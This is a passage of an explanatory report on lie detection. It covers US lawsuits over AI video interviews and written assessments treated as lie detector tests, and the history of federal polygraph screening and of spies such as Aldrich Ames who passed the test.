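Two teams of scholars who had reviewed the research on written tests in depth were cautiously optimistic about its quality. One prominent psychologist thought the tests were imperfect but better than any alternative. OTA declined to call them valid or invalid, concluding that the research did not clearly support or refute the claim that they could predict dishonest behaviour.

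Congress banned polygraph screening because employers could not show that it worked. Two years later, its research office found that the publishers of written honesty tests had not shown that their tests worked either, yet those tests remained legal under the Act. An applicant wrongly marked as dishonest by a written test loses the job, as does one who fails a polygraph test, but is less likely to find out why.

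### AI interviews and the Massachusetts law

Some employers now use software to score applicants' answers, faces or voices. In *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace*, guidance sent to staff in April 2024, the head of the Labor Department's wage and hour division wrote that some AI tools use eye measurements, voice analysis or tiny facial movements to suggest that someone is lying (Looman, 2024). Under the guidance, employers covered by the 1988 Act could not use the tools for this purpose unless an exemption applied. This is an agency's reading of the law, not a court ruling, but it fits the Act's broad definition of a lie detector. Software that scores only written answers is a harder case, because the Act covers devices similar to a polygraph and does not mention written tests.

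Massachusetts has a broader law, which covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used to help detect deception or judge a person's honesty. Every job application must also carry a notice that lie detector tests are unlawful. Applicants can sue as a group for at least $500 per violation.

In January 2021 Brendan Baker applied to the pharmacy chain CVS for a supply-chain job in Massachusetts and recorded a video interview on the HireVue platform. He did not get the job. In his *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), Baker alleged that the interview was an illegal lie detector test. Applicants could face questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" He alleged that HireVue sent the videos to another company's software, which tracked expressions such as contempt and smirks, and then gave employers an employability score for each applicant. He also quoted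 HireVue's marketing claim that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection".

A law journal article that Baker cited said that HireVue had recently stopped analyzing facial expressions, so it is unclear how far such analysis affected applicants like him. In February 2024, Judge Patti Saris refused CVS's request to dismiss the separate claim that its application form lacked the required notice (New England Biz Law Update, 2024). Baker and CVS settled his individual claims that July, according to Mealey's *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (2024). No judge ruled on the effect of the facial analysis or on whether the interview was a lie detector test.

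Within two months, Baker's lawyers had filed two similar suits against other retailers over the missing notice, according to *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), by the law firm Jones Day. By May 2025, the law firm Morgan Lewis was describing a growing wave of these suits in *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025). The number of suits is a poor measure of how many employers use AI to judge honesty, because an employer can break the notice rule without testing anyone.

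A federal judge addressed the main question in October 2025, when he dismissed a lie detector claim against the bank JPMorgan Chase. The applicant, Mozart Saint Cyr, had also recorded a HireVue interview. According to Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal*, Judge Brian Murphy held that Saint Cyr had shown only that the interviews could serve as lie detector tests, not that the bank had used them for that purpose. He sent the claim about the missing notice to a state court. Anne Cullen's *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (2026) reports that the judges at the July 2026 appeal hearing appeared to doubt that the tool was a lie detector.

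In February 2026, judges ruled on two suits claiming that written job assessments were lie detector tests. One judge dismissed a suit against AT&T, rejecting the argument that telling applicants to answer honestly turned an assessment into a lie detector test (Manganis, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*, 2026). Two weeks later, another judge let a suit against Amazon go ahead. Amazon's "Workstyle Assessment" asked applicants to rate statements about things like planning and reliability (The Employer Handbook, *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise*). Amazon had allegedly told applicants that it also looked for "suspicious behavior", including fabricated answers (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims*, 2026). The judge decided only that the assessment might plausibly be a lie detector test.

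Under Murphy's reading, the law applies based on why an employer uses a tool, whether or not the tool works. Employers can still use a video interview only to judge, say, how clearly someone speaks, but they have a reason to choose their words carefully. Fisher Phillips, which advises employers, told them to avoid vendors who promise "honesty scoring" and to train recruiters not to talk about detecting deception. The 1988 Act also depends on why an employer uses a device. A company that relabels an honesty score as "reliability" may therefore be harder to sue under either law, even if the software and its errors stay the same.

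## US government screening from 1983 to 2026

Federal agencies were arguing about how widely to test their own staff well before Congress exempted them from the 1988 Act. In January 1982 *The Washington Post* reported what officials had said at a closed Pentagon meeting about the cost of the administration's military plans. The Defense Department polygraphed people who had attended, and John Tillson, a manpower official, failed three times. He faced dismissal but kept his job after the reporter, George Wilson, told Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that Tillson was not the source. Few people accused of leaking get such help, because reporters almost never clear suspected sources.

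### Reagan's directive and the officials who resisted it

In March 1983 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 84 (NSDD-84). It required agencies to change their rules so that they could order employees with access to classified information to take a polygraph test during a leak investigation, and could punish those who refused. The directive also required officials with the most sensitive access to submit their later writings for government review. At about the same time, the Pentagon proposed using the polygraph to screen people for such access.

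These plans helped prompt OTA's 1983 review, and Congress barred the Pentagon from expanding its testing until April 1984. Reagan suspended the polygraph and writing-review provisions in 1984.

Reagan tried again in November 1985, after a run of espionage arrests, with a directive that would have extended polygraph testing to many more officials with access to secrets. Secretary of State George Shultz objected in public. He thought the test flagged innocent people and missed trained spies, and said he would leave the government the day he was told he was not trusted. The White House then narrowed the plan. Shultz could resist because the president wanted to keep him, which a clerk with the same clearance could not have counted on.

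Screening continued after both retreats. In 1985 Congress let the Defense Department run a trial of screening tests about espionage and related matters, limited to 3,500 people in the first year and 7,000 in the second, and it later made the authority permanent. In the early 2000s the department still used the polygraph almost exclusively for investigations and screened only people who needed exceptional clearances, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a research report for Congress (Cumming, 2007). In 2007 the department adopted the term "credibility assessment", which also covers techniques other than the polygraph.

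The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) relied much more on polygraph screening. In 1983, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that both agencies used the polygraph mainly as an interrogation technique to encourage admissions. NSA officials deciding on clearances cared more about what people said before and after the test than about the charts. OTA also found that the intelligence agencies' own research measured how useful the polygraph was, not how accurately it detected deception.

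### Two readings of Wen Ho Lee's charts

In 1998 US officials found intelligence suggesting that China had stolen secrets from the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories. The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. That December, a polygraph examiner working for the Energy Department asked Lee whether he had committed espionage or passed weapons secrets to anyone unauthorized to have them. The examiner judged his denials truthful, and other examiners who reviewed the charts for the department agreed.

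FBI examiners reviewed the same charts some weeks later and did not accept that Lee had passed. The bureau gave him its own test in February 1999 and concluded that he had failed. In March, agents told him so during a long interrogation and reminded him of the Rosenbergs, whom the government had executed for spying in 1953. He did not confess to espionage, and the Energy Department dismissed him the next day.

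In 2000, CBS News reported on the December test and consulted Richard Keifer, who had run the FBI's polygraph programme. He found that the scores overwhelmingly indicated truthfulness and could not see how anyone had read them otherwise.

The later criminal case did not settle who had read the charts correctly. Cumming notes that the FBI never charged Lee with espionage. The Justice Department indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, and he pleaded guilty to one count in 2000. Someone can mishandle files without giving them to a foreign government, so the plea does not show whether he answered truthfully about spying. Trained examiners reached incompatible opinions from the same recordings. When the FBI's examiners saw the charts, they knew that their bureau regarded Lee as a suspect in a major espionage case.

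### What the Energy Department did with the review it asked for

The Energy Department began its first screening programme in March 1999. It gave three reasons. Tests would deter leaks and reveal them early, speed up temporary clearances, and help employees who were under suspicion to resolve the matter. Congress and the department then disagreed for years about how many people to include, as Cumming's history shows:

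| Date | Decision or proposal | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department starts screening staff in high-risk programmes | About 800 people |
| August 1999 | The department proposes adding contractors with sensitive access | 3,000 people |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress makes testing mandatory and adds more programmes | 13,000 people |
| December 1999 | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson argues that a smaller group is enough | 800 people |
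| 2000 | Congress adds staff with access to certain intelligence | Potentially more than 20,000 people by 2003 |
| September 2003 | Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow recommends a cutback | About 4,500 people |
| October 2006 | The department issues its final rule | Fewer than 2,300 tests a year |

Richardson's retreat followed protests by laboratory scientists. A panel that reviewed the laboratories for the House intelligence committee in 2000 found attitudes there ranging from rational doubt to irrational hostility. The panel observed that scientists were used to precise and reliable techniques, unlike the polygraph. It still called the polygraph essential to counterintelligence, but added that it would not work until the people who had to take it accepted it. That requirement fits a test that works by persuading people to talk better than it fits a valid test.

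The department commissioned the National Research Council's review during this dispute. In 2001 Congress told the department to write new rules that took account of the council's findings and minimized leaks. In 2002 the council's committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen employees.

In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed to keep screening anyway. He argued that the department used a failed test only to start a closer investigation, never as the sole basis for action against an employee. The National Research Council had written that any agency that screened should use results this way, but Abraham treated this condition as support for screening.

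Two senators from New Mexico, where Los Alamos is, criticized the proposal. Jeff Bingaman warned that an inaccurate test could give the department false confidence, which "can be the real danger to national security". Pete Domenici asked the department to reconsider.

In September McSlarrow told the Senate that he had recommended a much smaller programme. He said it should test fewer people because the committee doubted the tests' accuracy, and add random testing because the committee thought random tests probably deter misconduct better than predictable ones. In early 2005 the department proposed a rule along these lines, under which it would test a small share of a pool of about 6,000 people each year.

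The final rule, in October 2006, ended general screening of applicants and employees "without specific cause". Of the five causes it listed, one was a foreign connection found during a counterintelligence review, one was a specific incident, and two covered staff whose work with other agencies required a test. The fifth was random selection for a counterintelligence review. The department has no particular reason to suspect people it picks at random, so testing them is still screening, even though the rule counts random selection as a cause.

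The 2006 rule also required audio and video recordings of every examination. People could request the recordings under freedom of information law, though the department did not have to adopt a policy of releasing them.

The review changed the department's practice, but only after four years and under pressure from employees and senators as well as scientists. The CIA and the NSA continued polygraph screening, although the review's findings about looking for rare spies applied to them too.

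### The FBI and the border agency

The FBI began giving applicants polygraph tests in 1994 but did not routinely test existing staff. In 2001, after the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, the bureau's director, Louis Freeh, ordered tests for about 500 employees with access to the most sensitive intelligence. The FBI later made periodic tests part of its security reviews.

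As polygraph testing expanded, the FBI had to decide what to do about employees whose results it could not explain. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the bureau had not always followed its own rules on letting these employees keep their access to sensitive intelligence. A manager cannot tell from an unexplained result whether leaving the employee in place is a security risk or restricting the employee is unfair.

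After a hiring boom and a series of corruption cases at US Customs and Border Protection, Congress required the agency, from 2013, to give a lie detector test to every applicant for a law enforcement post. The Associated Press reported in January 2017 that about two-thirds of applicants were failing, more than double the average rate at eight other law enforcement agencies that supplied figures.

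The agency was short of officers, and some members of Congress blamed the test. Officials defended it with examples of what applicants had disclosed. One had said that a relative wanted him to use the job to help smuggle cocaine. Congress allowed the agency to waive the test for some veterans who already held high-level clearances. In 2018, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security concluded that most complaints about the tests were ambiguous or unfounded. That finding concerns how examiners treated applicants, not how often truthful people failed.

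### The case for utility

The agencies can argue more persuasively that screening prompts admissions than that charts reveal lies. Applicants for sensitive posts may have a history of drug use, theft or foreign contacts that no record shows and no neighbour has noticed. If they disclose it only to an examiner, the examination is useful regardless of the chart's accuracy. It may also discourage thieves and spies from applying. The National Research Council accepted that screening had some utility of these kinds and could raise public confidence in security agencies, but attributed all these benefits to people's beliefs about the test.

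According to Cumming, the American Polygraph Association defends screening tests by arguing that they record the same bodily responses as specific-incident tests and may rest on the same psychology, so there is no reason to expect them to be much less accurate. But screening questions are much vaguer, which would matter even if the sensors were identical.

The FBI once gave unusually full figures on admissions. In the late 1990s Donald Kerr, the head of its laboratory, told the Senate what had happened to about 16,200 applicants tested since 1994:

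| Result | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Passed | 12,930 |
| Judged to be withholding information | 3,270 |
| Of these, later admitted withholding something of substance | 1,170 |
| Of these, admitted nothing of substance | 2,100 |

The 1,170 admissions helped the FBI, since some of those people had presumably hidden things that would have disqualified them. The figures are much weaker evidence that the charts could detect deception. The FBI did not know how many of the other 2,100 people who failed were truthful. It also did not know how many of the 12,930 who passed had hidden something, because examiners normally press only people who have failed. The bureau could have interrogated a few hundred randomly chosen applicants who had passed, just as hard and for just as long, and compared the two groups' admission rates. Similar rates would have meant that the interrogation, rather than the charts,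 accounted for the admissions.

In 2017 the Homeland Security inspector general found that the border agency had given polygraph tests to applicants who had already made disqualifying admissions on their forms or in the pretest interview. It gave more than 2,300 such tests over four years, at a cost of about $5.1 million. An agency that counts these applicants among the polygraph's successes is counting admissions made before the machine recorded anything.

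### Machines that only seem to work

Psychologists have shown that a machine can get people to disclose things even if it measures nothing. In 1971 Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a method they called the *bogus pipeline*. The experimenter attaches electrodes to a volunteer and says that the machine can read the volunteer's true attitudes from tiny muscle signals. To demonstrate, the machine appears to give the right answers to several questions, but the experimenter has secretly obtained those answers beforehand. The experimenter then asks the questions being studied, and the volunteer has to guess what the machine will show.

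Sigall and Richard Page used the method the same year to study racial stereotypes. White students attached to the machine described Black Americans less favourably than students who filled in ratings without it. The researchers inferred that the machine had made the students less willing to give polite answers.

Other researchers applied the idea to behaviour. In 1977 Richard Evans and colleagues collected saliva from schoolchildren after showing them a film explaining that saliva could reveal smoking. These children were more likely to report smoking than children who had not seen the film. In 1978 Barbara Quigley-Fernandez and James Tedeschi arranged for students to receive improper help with a test and then asked them about it. Students attached to a fake lie detector were more likely to confess. In 1993 Neal Roese and David Jamieson pooled two decades of such experiments and found a reliable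 effect.

The trick with the answers closely resembles the stacked deck that Keeler used in the 1930s. It also explains how an honest examiner can come to believe that the polygraph works. The examiner sees a reaction, asks about it, hears an admission and takes that as confirmation. The examiner would often hear admissions even if the machine's reactions were random, because many people are hiding something and some will disclose it when an apparently infallible device seems to have caught them.

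These experiments support the agencies' claim that tests get people to disclose information. But they are a limited guide to security screening, because a student who admits to a prejudice or a child who admits to smoking has little to lose, while an applicant may lose a career and a spy may go to prison. The effect also depends on trust in the machine, and the people who trust it are not necessarily those who pose the greatest risk.

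Deterrence is even harder to check, because a theft that never happens leaves no record. An agency could compare leaks or security violations in similar offices with and without testing. The Energy Department's changing rules between 1999 and 2006 might have allowed this comparison, but Cumming reports no such study. In 2003 Congress provided $500,000 for research on alternatives to the polygraph, a small sum given that agencies were conducting thousands of examinations every year.

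### People who fail

Most of the harm from false positives falls on applicants, who are usually in the weakest position to object. An applicant whom the FBI rejects can ask for another test but has no right to a hearing on whether the first was accurate. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' civil service appeals could not review the substance of a security clearance denial. Employees can appeal within their agencies, but they can rarely get an outside judge to decide whether a polygraph result was wrong.

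A failed test can also damage a career without ending it. Mark Mallah, an FBI agent in New York, failed one in 1995. Colleagues searched his home, followed him and questioned people he knew. After more than a year and a half, the bureau returned him to duty without charging him, and he soon resigned. An employee in his position can't prove that a reaction on a chart was innocent, and investigators who find no crime can always wonder whether they looked hard enough.

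Failure rates differ so much between agencies that the result may depend on where a person applies. In Kerr's figures, about 20 per cent of FBI applicants failed, compared with about two-thirds at the border agency two decades later. One agency may have more dishonest applicants than another, but agencies also ask different questions, set different cut-offs and treat inconclusive charts differently. Honts pointed out in criticizing the FBI's policy that an agency mainly concerned with not passing guilty people can fail most innocent ones. An outsider who knows only the failure rate cannot separate these causes.

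Counting admissions as successes also gives examiners a reason to keep asking about private matters after they have finished the security questions. In 2012 the news organization McClatchy reported that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, had pressed examiners to collect personal confessions and rewarded those who obtained many. The office denied acting improperly.

### The leak inquiries of 2025

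In 2012, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered intelligence agencies to add a question about unauthorized disclosures to the standard polygraph test they used for routine screening. Leaks are still among the basic subjects under the directive now in force. In 2025, several departments also began testing people specifically to find out who had spoken to reporters.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began a crackdown on leaks at the Pentagon in March 2025. It came to include extensive polygraph testing of civilian and military staff, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pentagon fires top general for alleged leaks to the media*. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that the White House had stopped some tests in the spring after Patrick Weaver, one of Hegseth's advisers, complained. In October, the newspaper described plans for random tests and confidentiality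 agreements covering more than 5,000 people.

The Department of Homeland Security also tested staff to find leakers. *The New York Times* reported in July 2025 that FBI examiners had asked some employees whether they had said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash Patel. The bureau would learn about an employee's opinion of Patel from a truthful "yes," but very little about whether the employee could keep a secret.

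### The Joint Staff tests and the case of General Sylvia

In summer 2026, news organizations published details of how far US stocks of long-range missiles and Patriot interceptors had fallen during the war with Iran. Investigators responded with an unusually large round of polygraph tests. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reported that several dozen people took them, including officials from Central Command, which oversees US forces in the Middle East. *The New York Times* put the number at about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, all tested in August. Loving (2026) relayed in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* that examiners asked them whether they had given journalists unauthorized information.

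The Joint Staff has between 1,500 and 2,000 members, according to Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026), so investigators tested roughly 3 per cent of them. According to The Express Tribune's *High-ranking US military officials subjected to polygraph tests over information leaks* (2026), the military used its own investigators and did not involve the FBI, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not take a test.

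Two sources told CBS News that nobody had failed the questions about leaking to the media. The examiners had also asked about other national security matters, but the sources did not give those results.

Although every Pentagon official passed, a leaker could have been among them. In the National Research Council's example of 10,000 employees, a low cut-off fails 16 per cent of loyal people. At that rate, 50 truthful officials would have about a one in 6,000 chance of all passing, if their results were independent. The example's high cut-off raises that chance to about four in five, but a leaker would also have a four in five chance of passing. So if these tests were about as accurate as the example's, the Pentagon was probably using a lenient standard, or examiners were retesting and questioning people until they could explain away the reactions. In either case, a leaker had a good chance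 of passing.

Only a very small group had seen the munitions figures, according to CBS News, so each person tested was more likely to be the source than in ordinary screening. But even if one of the 50 had leaked the figures, about eight innocent colleagues would have failed a test with the low cut-off, and the leaker would most likely have failed too.

At the end of October Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, who led planning and strategy on the Joint Staff. Caputo and Novelly (2026) give the reasons in *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says*, citing an internal Pentagon report and a US official. Sylvia had failed four polygraph tests and then admitted on video to disclosing classified information about Ukraine and Iran. They write that he had met a reporter at a diner in Virginia and briefed him from notes taken while reading a classified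 document. Børding (2026), in the Danish newspaper article *Dumpede løgnedetektortest tre gange*, gives the number of failed tests as three.

None of these accounts makes clear whether Sylvia was among those tested in August. If he was, either the sources who told CBS News that nobody had failed were wrong or he failed a later test. Otherwise, investigators either tested him separately or left him, the head of planning, out of their first search for a leaker on the Joint Staff.

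The polygraph's best public case from the recent inquiries is that of Sylvia, an official who failed the test and then reportedly described meetings, notes and deleted messages in detail. In early November the Justice Department was investigating and a court-martial was possible, according to *Fired general accused of being source for Wall Street Journal, NYT* (Caputo, 2026). Sylvia could not be reached for comment, and no court had tested the allegations.

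Even if every admission is true, the case does not show how much the polygraph charts contributed. The published accounts do not explain what led investigators to Sylvia or what other evidence they had when they questioned him. He also handed over his phone for examination. The internal report's wording, that he "had trouble passing multiple polygraph interviews", could cover inconclusive results as well as clear failures.

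Four failed tests are not four independent pieces of evidence, because someone who reacts strongly to a question out of fear will probably react to it again the next day. Tillson failed three tests in 1982, and the reporter who had received the leak said Tillson was not the source. Sylvia's case differs from Tillson's because of the admissions.

Someone then leaked Sylvia's results. Lawyers told CBS News (*Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws*) that the official who revealed them might have broken the law, and Gosztola (2026) reached the same view in *Leak Outing Fired General As Alleged Leaker Likely Violated Privacy Law*. The Joint Staff had issued a warm statement about Sylvia but withdrew it after learning why he had been dismissed. A truthful person would find it very hard to recover from a public report of four failed tests.

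Former officials disagree about whether such inquiries are worth it. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) drew on a 27-year CIA career to argue that the tests are "more theater than fact" and convey a certainty they do not deserve. But even if the tests are unreliable, people can have good reason to fear them when their jobs depend on the results, and the agencies' deterrence argument relies on that fear.

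### What agencies do not publish

No agency publishes an error rate for its screening tests. To calculate one, an agency would have to independently check the answers of a sample of employees, including many who passed.

Simpler figures are also missing, such as a regular public count of how many people each agency tests, fails and turns away, which would let outsiders compare agencies that hire for similar work. Congress could judge how much the polygraph adds to an interview if agencies separated admissions made before the first chart from those made after it, and serious offences from trivial ones. The Energy Department did not estimate in its 2006 rule how many people it would test, as Cumming notes.

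Some of these records may exist in classified files. The intelligence agencies have said for decades that secret research supports their confidence in the polygraph. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a detailed account of who passes and why, which is a reason to withhold individual cases and the details of questions. There is less reason to withhold totals, which the FBI gave the Senate in the 1990s without obvious harm to its hiring. In 2026 the Pentagon declined to comment on "internal personnel or investigative matters", so the public learned the results of the Joint Staff tests only from unnamed officials.

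## Spies who passed polygraph examinations

Agencies keep most polygraph screening results secret, but official investigators sometimes publish a spy's polygraph history after a damaging betrayal. That history can show whether the spy passed and whether anyone relied on the result. A mistaken pass does much less harm if colleagues keep investigating the person.

### Aldrich Ames in 1986

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet operations, offered his services to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, in April 1985. That June he gave it documents identifying more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most important Soviet sources. He kept spying until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. The fullest public account of his polygraph tests is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which drew heavily on an investigation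 by the CIA's inspector general.

Ames took a polygraph test on 2 May 1986, before a posting to Rome. The CIA had fallen behind with retesting its staff, and this was his first test in about ten years. He later said that the prospect had made him "very anxious and tremendously worried". He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever "pitched" him, meaning asked him to work for it.

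Ames had several explanations. His division tried to recruit Soviet officials, a recent defector might have told the KGB about him, and he worried that someone might approach him in Rome. The examiner decided that talking had eased Ames's concerns, ran the questions again and passed him. Supervisors agreed. An honest officer in the same job could have given the same explanations, so they didn't show whether Ames was honest.

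FBI examiners read Ames's 1986 charts in June 1993 and concluded that the CIA had never resolved his reaction to the pitch question. They also saw significant signs of deception on questions about disclosing classified information, which the CIA's examiner had apparently missed. This suggests that the CIA's examiner had good evidence and explained it away. But the FBI had been investigating Ames intensively for about three months by then, and its examiners presumably knew he was a suspect, as FBI examiners did in the Wen Ho Lee case. The Senate committee called the reaction to the pitch question "consistently deceptive" in one part of its report and "slight" in another.

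Passing the 1986 polygraph let Ames go to Rome, where he learned the true identities of CIA agents and carried classified documents out of the office in shopping bags. He told investigators that passing had also given him confidence. Nobody yet suspected him in particular, so the result did not close an inquiry, and the test came too late to protect the sources he had betrayed the previous June.

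### The second pass, in 1991

In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. The one investigator assigned found three large currency transactions, then left for two months' training and afterwards had to work on other leads. By late 1990 the CIA team looking for a spy wanted Ames to take a polygraph test, but waited for his routine test the following spring to avoid alerting him.

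For the same reason, they wanted the test to look routine. The examiner and a supervisor knew there was some question about Ames's money, but neither remembered seeing the memo that set out the details. On 12 April 1991 the examiner asked Ames whether he was concealing any financial difficulties. He said no and showed no sign of deception. His answer may well have been true, since the KGB had paid him more than $1.8 million by May 1989. The examiner did not ask about the house or the car.

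Ames also showed no reaction when asked whether he was working for a foreign intelligence service, but he reacted to a question about concealing contacts with foreigners and was still reacting after several hours. The examiner stopped and called the test incomplete. Four days later Ames was tested by a different examiner, showed no such reaction and passed. The first examiner wrote in the file notes that he or she did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

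Security staff had meanwhile interviewed Ames's colleagues, who described unexplained spending, an unlocked safe and frequent contacts with Soviet and East European officials. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took the remark back. The report on these interviews reached the Office of Security, which also ran the polygraph programme, on the day of the first polygraph session. According to the CIA Inspector General, neither examiner had the report when testing Ames, and both said that such details could have changed their approach.

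The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the investigators took the polygraph pass, together with the background report, as giving Ames "a clean bill of health". In July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family of Ames's Colombian wife was financially stable and well connected. That seemed to explain Ames's money, and in the autumn the investigators paused the Ames inquiry. In September he returned to the Soviet division to lead a study of the KGB, which again gave him access to the division's staff and records.

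It is less clear how much Ames's passing result delayed the investigation. A joint CIA and FBI team formed that summer still put him at the top of its list of 29 priority suspects. The team also had a longer list of 198 people and decided to test every current employee on it who had not taken a polygraph test since 1985, which excluded Ames. The financial inquiry resumed in spring 1992, and by August investigators had matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official.

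The passed polygraph and the misleading report from Bogotá therefore probably contributed to a delay of some months. The CIA Inspector General blamed a longer delay of at least two years on the failure to assign enough people to the financial inquiry. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the information linking the deposits to the meetings had been available since 1986, but nobody had asked for it.

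### Why the tests failed

The inspector general called the 1986 test deficient and the 1991 sessions badly coordinated, but he was reluctant to condemn the technique. He thought the main failure was that CIA offices had not shared what they knew about Ames. The Senate committee went further and wanted the CIA to be far more cautious about relying on polygraph results. Ames had told investigators that he used no drugs or special technique to pass, and the committee thought that, if this was true, better-informed examiners would not be enough.

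Some current and former CIA examiners said the charts were invalid because the examiners had been too friendly, so Ames did not fear detection and his body did not respond as it should. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Ames's own account of his fear, his reactions in both years and the FBI's reading of the 1986 charts.

Even if the examiners are right about the session's atmosphere, supervisors approved the 1986 result at the time. If an agency discovers such a problem only after it arrests the person, it cannot know which of its other passes to trust.

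Telling examiners more about a suspect could improve the interview. Ames said he had prepared for questions about his house and had a notarized letter drawn up that made the money look like a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody asked. An examiner who knew about the cash could have sent investigators to check the letter. But that examiner would also have expected guilt from the start, even from an honest officer with a rich wife.

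### A colleague who had trouble with the test

The CIA had already investigated another officer in Ames's division for spending too much. The two inquiries, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described them, make an uncomfortable comparison:

| | Ames | His colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraph history | Passed in 1986 and 1991 | Damaging admissions, none about security as such; difficulty getting through routine tests |
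| Tip about spending | 1989 | 1988 |
| Explanation for the money | Wife's family | Spouse's inheritance |
| Result of checking it | Limited inquiries seemed to support a false story | The employee showed that it was true |
| Access to secrets | Continued | CIA removed the employee from sensitive operations |

The colleague had no connection with the betrayed sources. The inquiry took about a year and diverted the only investigator assigned to find out who had betrayed them. The colleague, who found the polygraph tests difficult, lost access to secrets, while the spy kept his access after passing them. The polygraph was not the only reason for the different treatment, since the CIA had no consistent method for choosing whom to investigate.

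### Ana Montes

Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in 1984, when she worked at the Justice Department. The next year she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she became one of the government's leading analysts of Cuba. She passed a polygraph test in 1994 and kept spying until her arrest in September 2001.

According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), the DIA's counterintelligence tests covered espionage and unauthorized contacts with foreigners, among other subjects. Montes was guilty of both, so she could hardly have denied either truthfully, whereas the question about Ames's finances left more room for a truthful denial. People can defeat polygraph tests, and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to help its agents do so.

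The effect of Montes passing her polygraph is less clear. In April 1996 a co-worker reported her to DIA security. That February, Cuba had shot down two planes flown by a Cuban exile group. The day before the shootdown, American officials had attended a meeting, arranged by Montes, with a think tank whose delegation had just visited Cuba. Someone from the think tank then told the press that the US government shared the blame. The co-worker suspected that Cuban intelligence had planned all of this to influence American opinion.

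A DIA investigator interviewed Montes in November. She first thought the interview was a routine security review, and she relaxed when she realized he was asking about the planes. Other officials' accounts of the think-tank meeting matched hers, and he could not substantiate the complaint. The inspector general attributed this outcome to the interviews, so it would be wrong to blame the polygraph. Her earlier polygraph pass might have made the investigator less suspicious without his recording it, but this is speculation.

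Montes kept her clearance after a routine review that ended in March 1997, and over the next few years she gained access to more secret programmes. Officials postponed another polygraph test in March 2001, when investigators were already building a case against her. They had been looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, who they first assumed worked at the CIA. One of their main leads was that the agent had travelled to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

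### Chin, Koecher and the Cuban double agents

Less is public about two earlier cases at the CIA. Larry Wu-tai Chin, a translator, gave secrets to China for about three decades and reportedly passed a polygraph test around 1970. He retired from the agency in 1981, and the FBI arrested him in 1985 after a Chinese defector gave information about him. Karl Koecher, a Czechoslovak intelligence agent who had come to the United States posing as a refugee, reportedly passed the CIA's polygraph test before it hired him as a translator in 1973. Passing probably mattered more in Koecher's case, because the CIA might never have hired him otherwise.

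Cuba deceived the CIA on a larger scale. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, Cuba ran a highly effective programme from 1978 to 1987 to plant double agents on American intelligence services. It ended when a Cuban intelligence officer defected and revealed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards* quoted a former CIA official as saying that Cuban double agents had passed polygraph tests in the mid-1980s. It also reported that Stansfield Turner, a former director of the agency, had warned against relying too heavily on the test.

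A double agent who passes a polygraph can do a different kind of harm from an employee who steals documents, because the CIA may believe the agent's reports. A second or third pass by agents from the same network should not add much confidence. One hostile service had chosen and prepared all of these agents, so if one could pass, the others probably could too.

### Robert Hanssen, whom nobody tested

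Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. In 25 years, the FBI never asked him to take a polygraph test or disclose his finances (Department of Justice Inspector General, *A Review of the FBI's Performance*, 2003). His case is therefore no evidence of what the polygraph can detect. But the inspector general listed the lack of counterintelligence polygraph tests as one reason the FBI had little in place to deter a spy.

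The FBI also lacked more direct checks. Hanssen often searched its computer system for his own name and address to find out whether he was under investigation. The system could record such searches, but the bureau did not review the records unless someone had made an allegation.

While Hanssen was still spying, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. Press accounts later identified him as Brian Kelley and reported that the FBI continued to investigate him after he passed a polygraph test. Neither the FBI, which discounted Kelley's correct result, nor the CIA, which had relaxed after Ames passed while spying, could tell from the chart whether a pass was correct.

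### Cases in which testing helped

Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia, is the best counter-example. According to the FBI's affidavit, his routine polygraph tests in late 1995 showed signs of deception on questions about contacts with foreign intelligence services. Investigators then found that large bank deposits had followed his foreign trips. The FBI arrested him in November 1996, and he pleaded guilty the next year.

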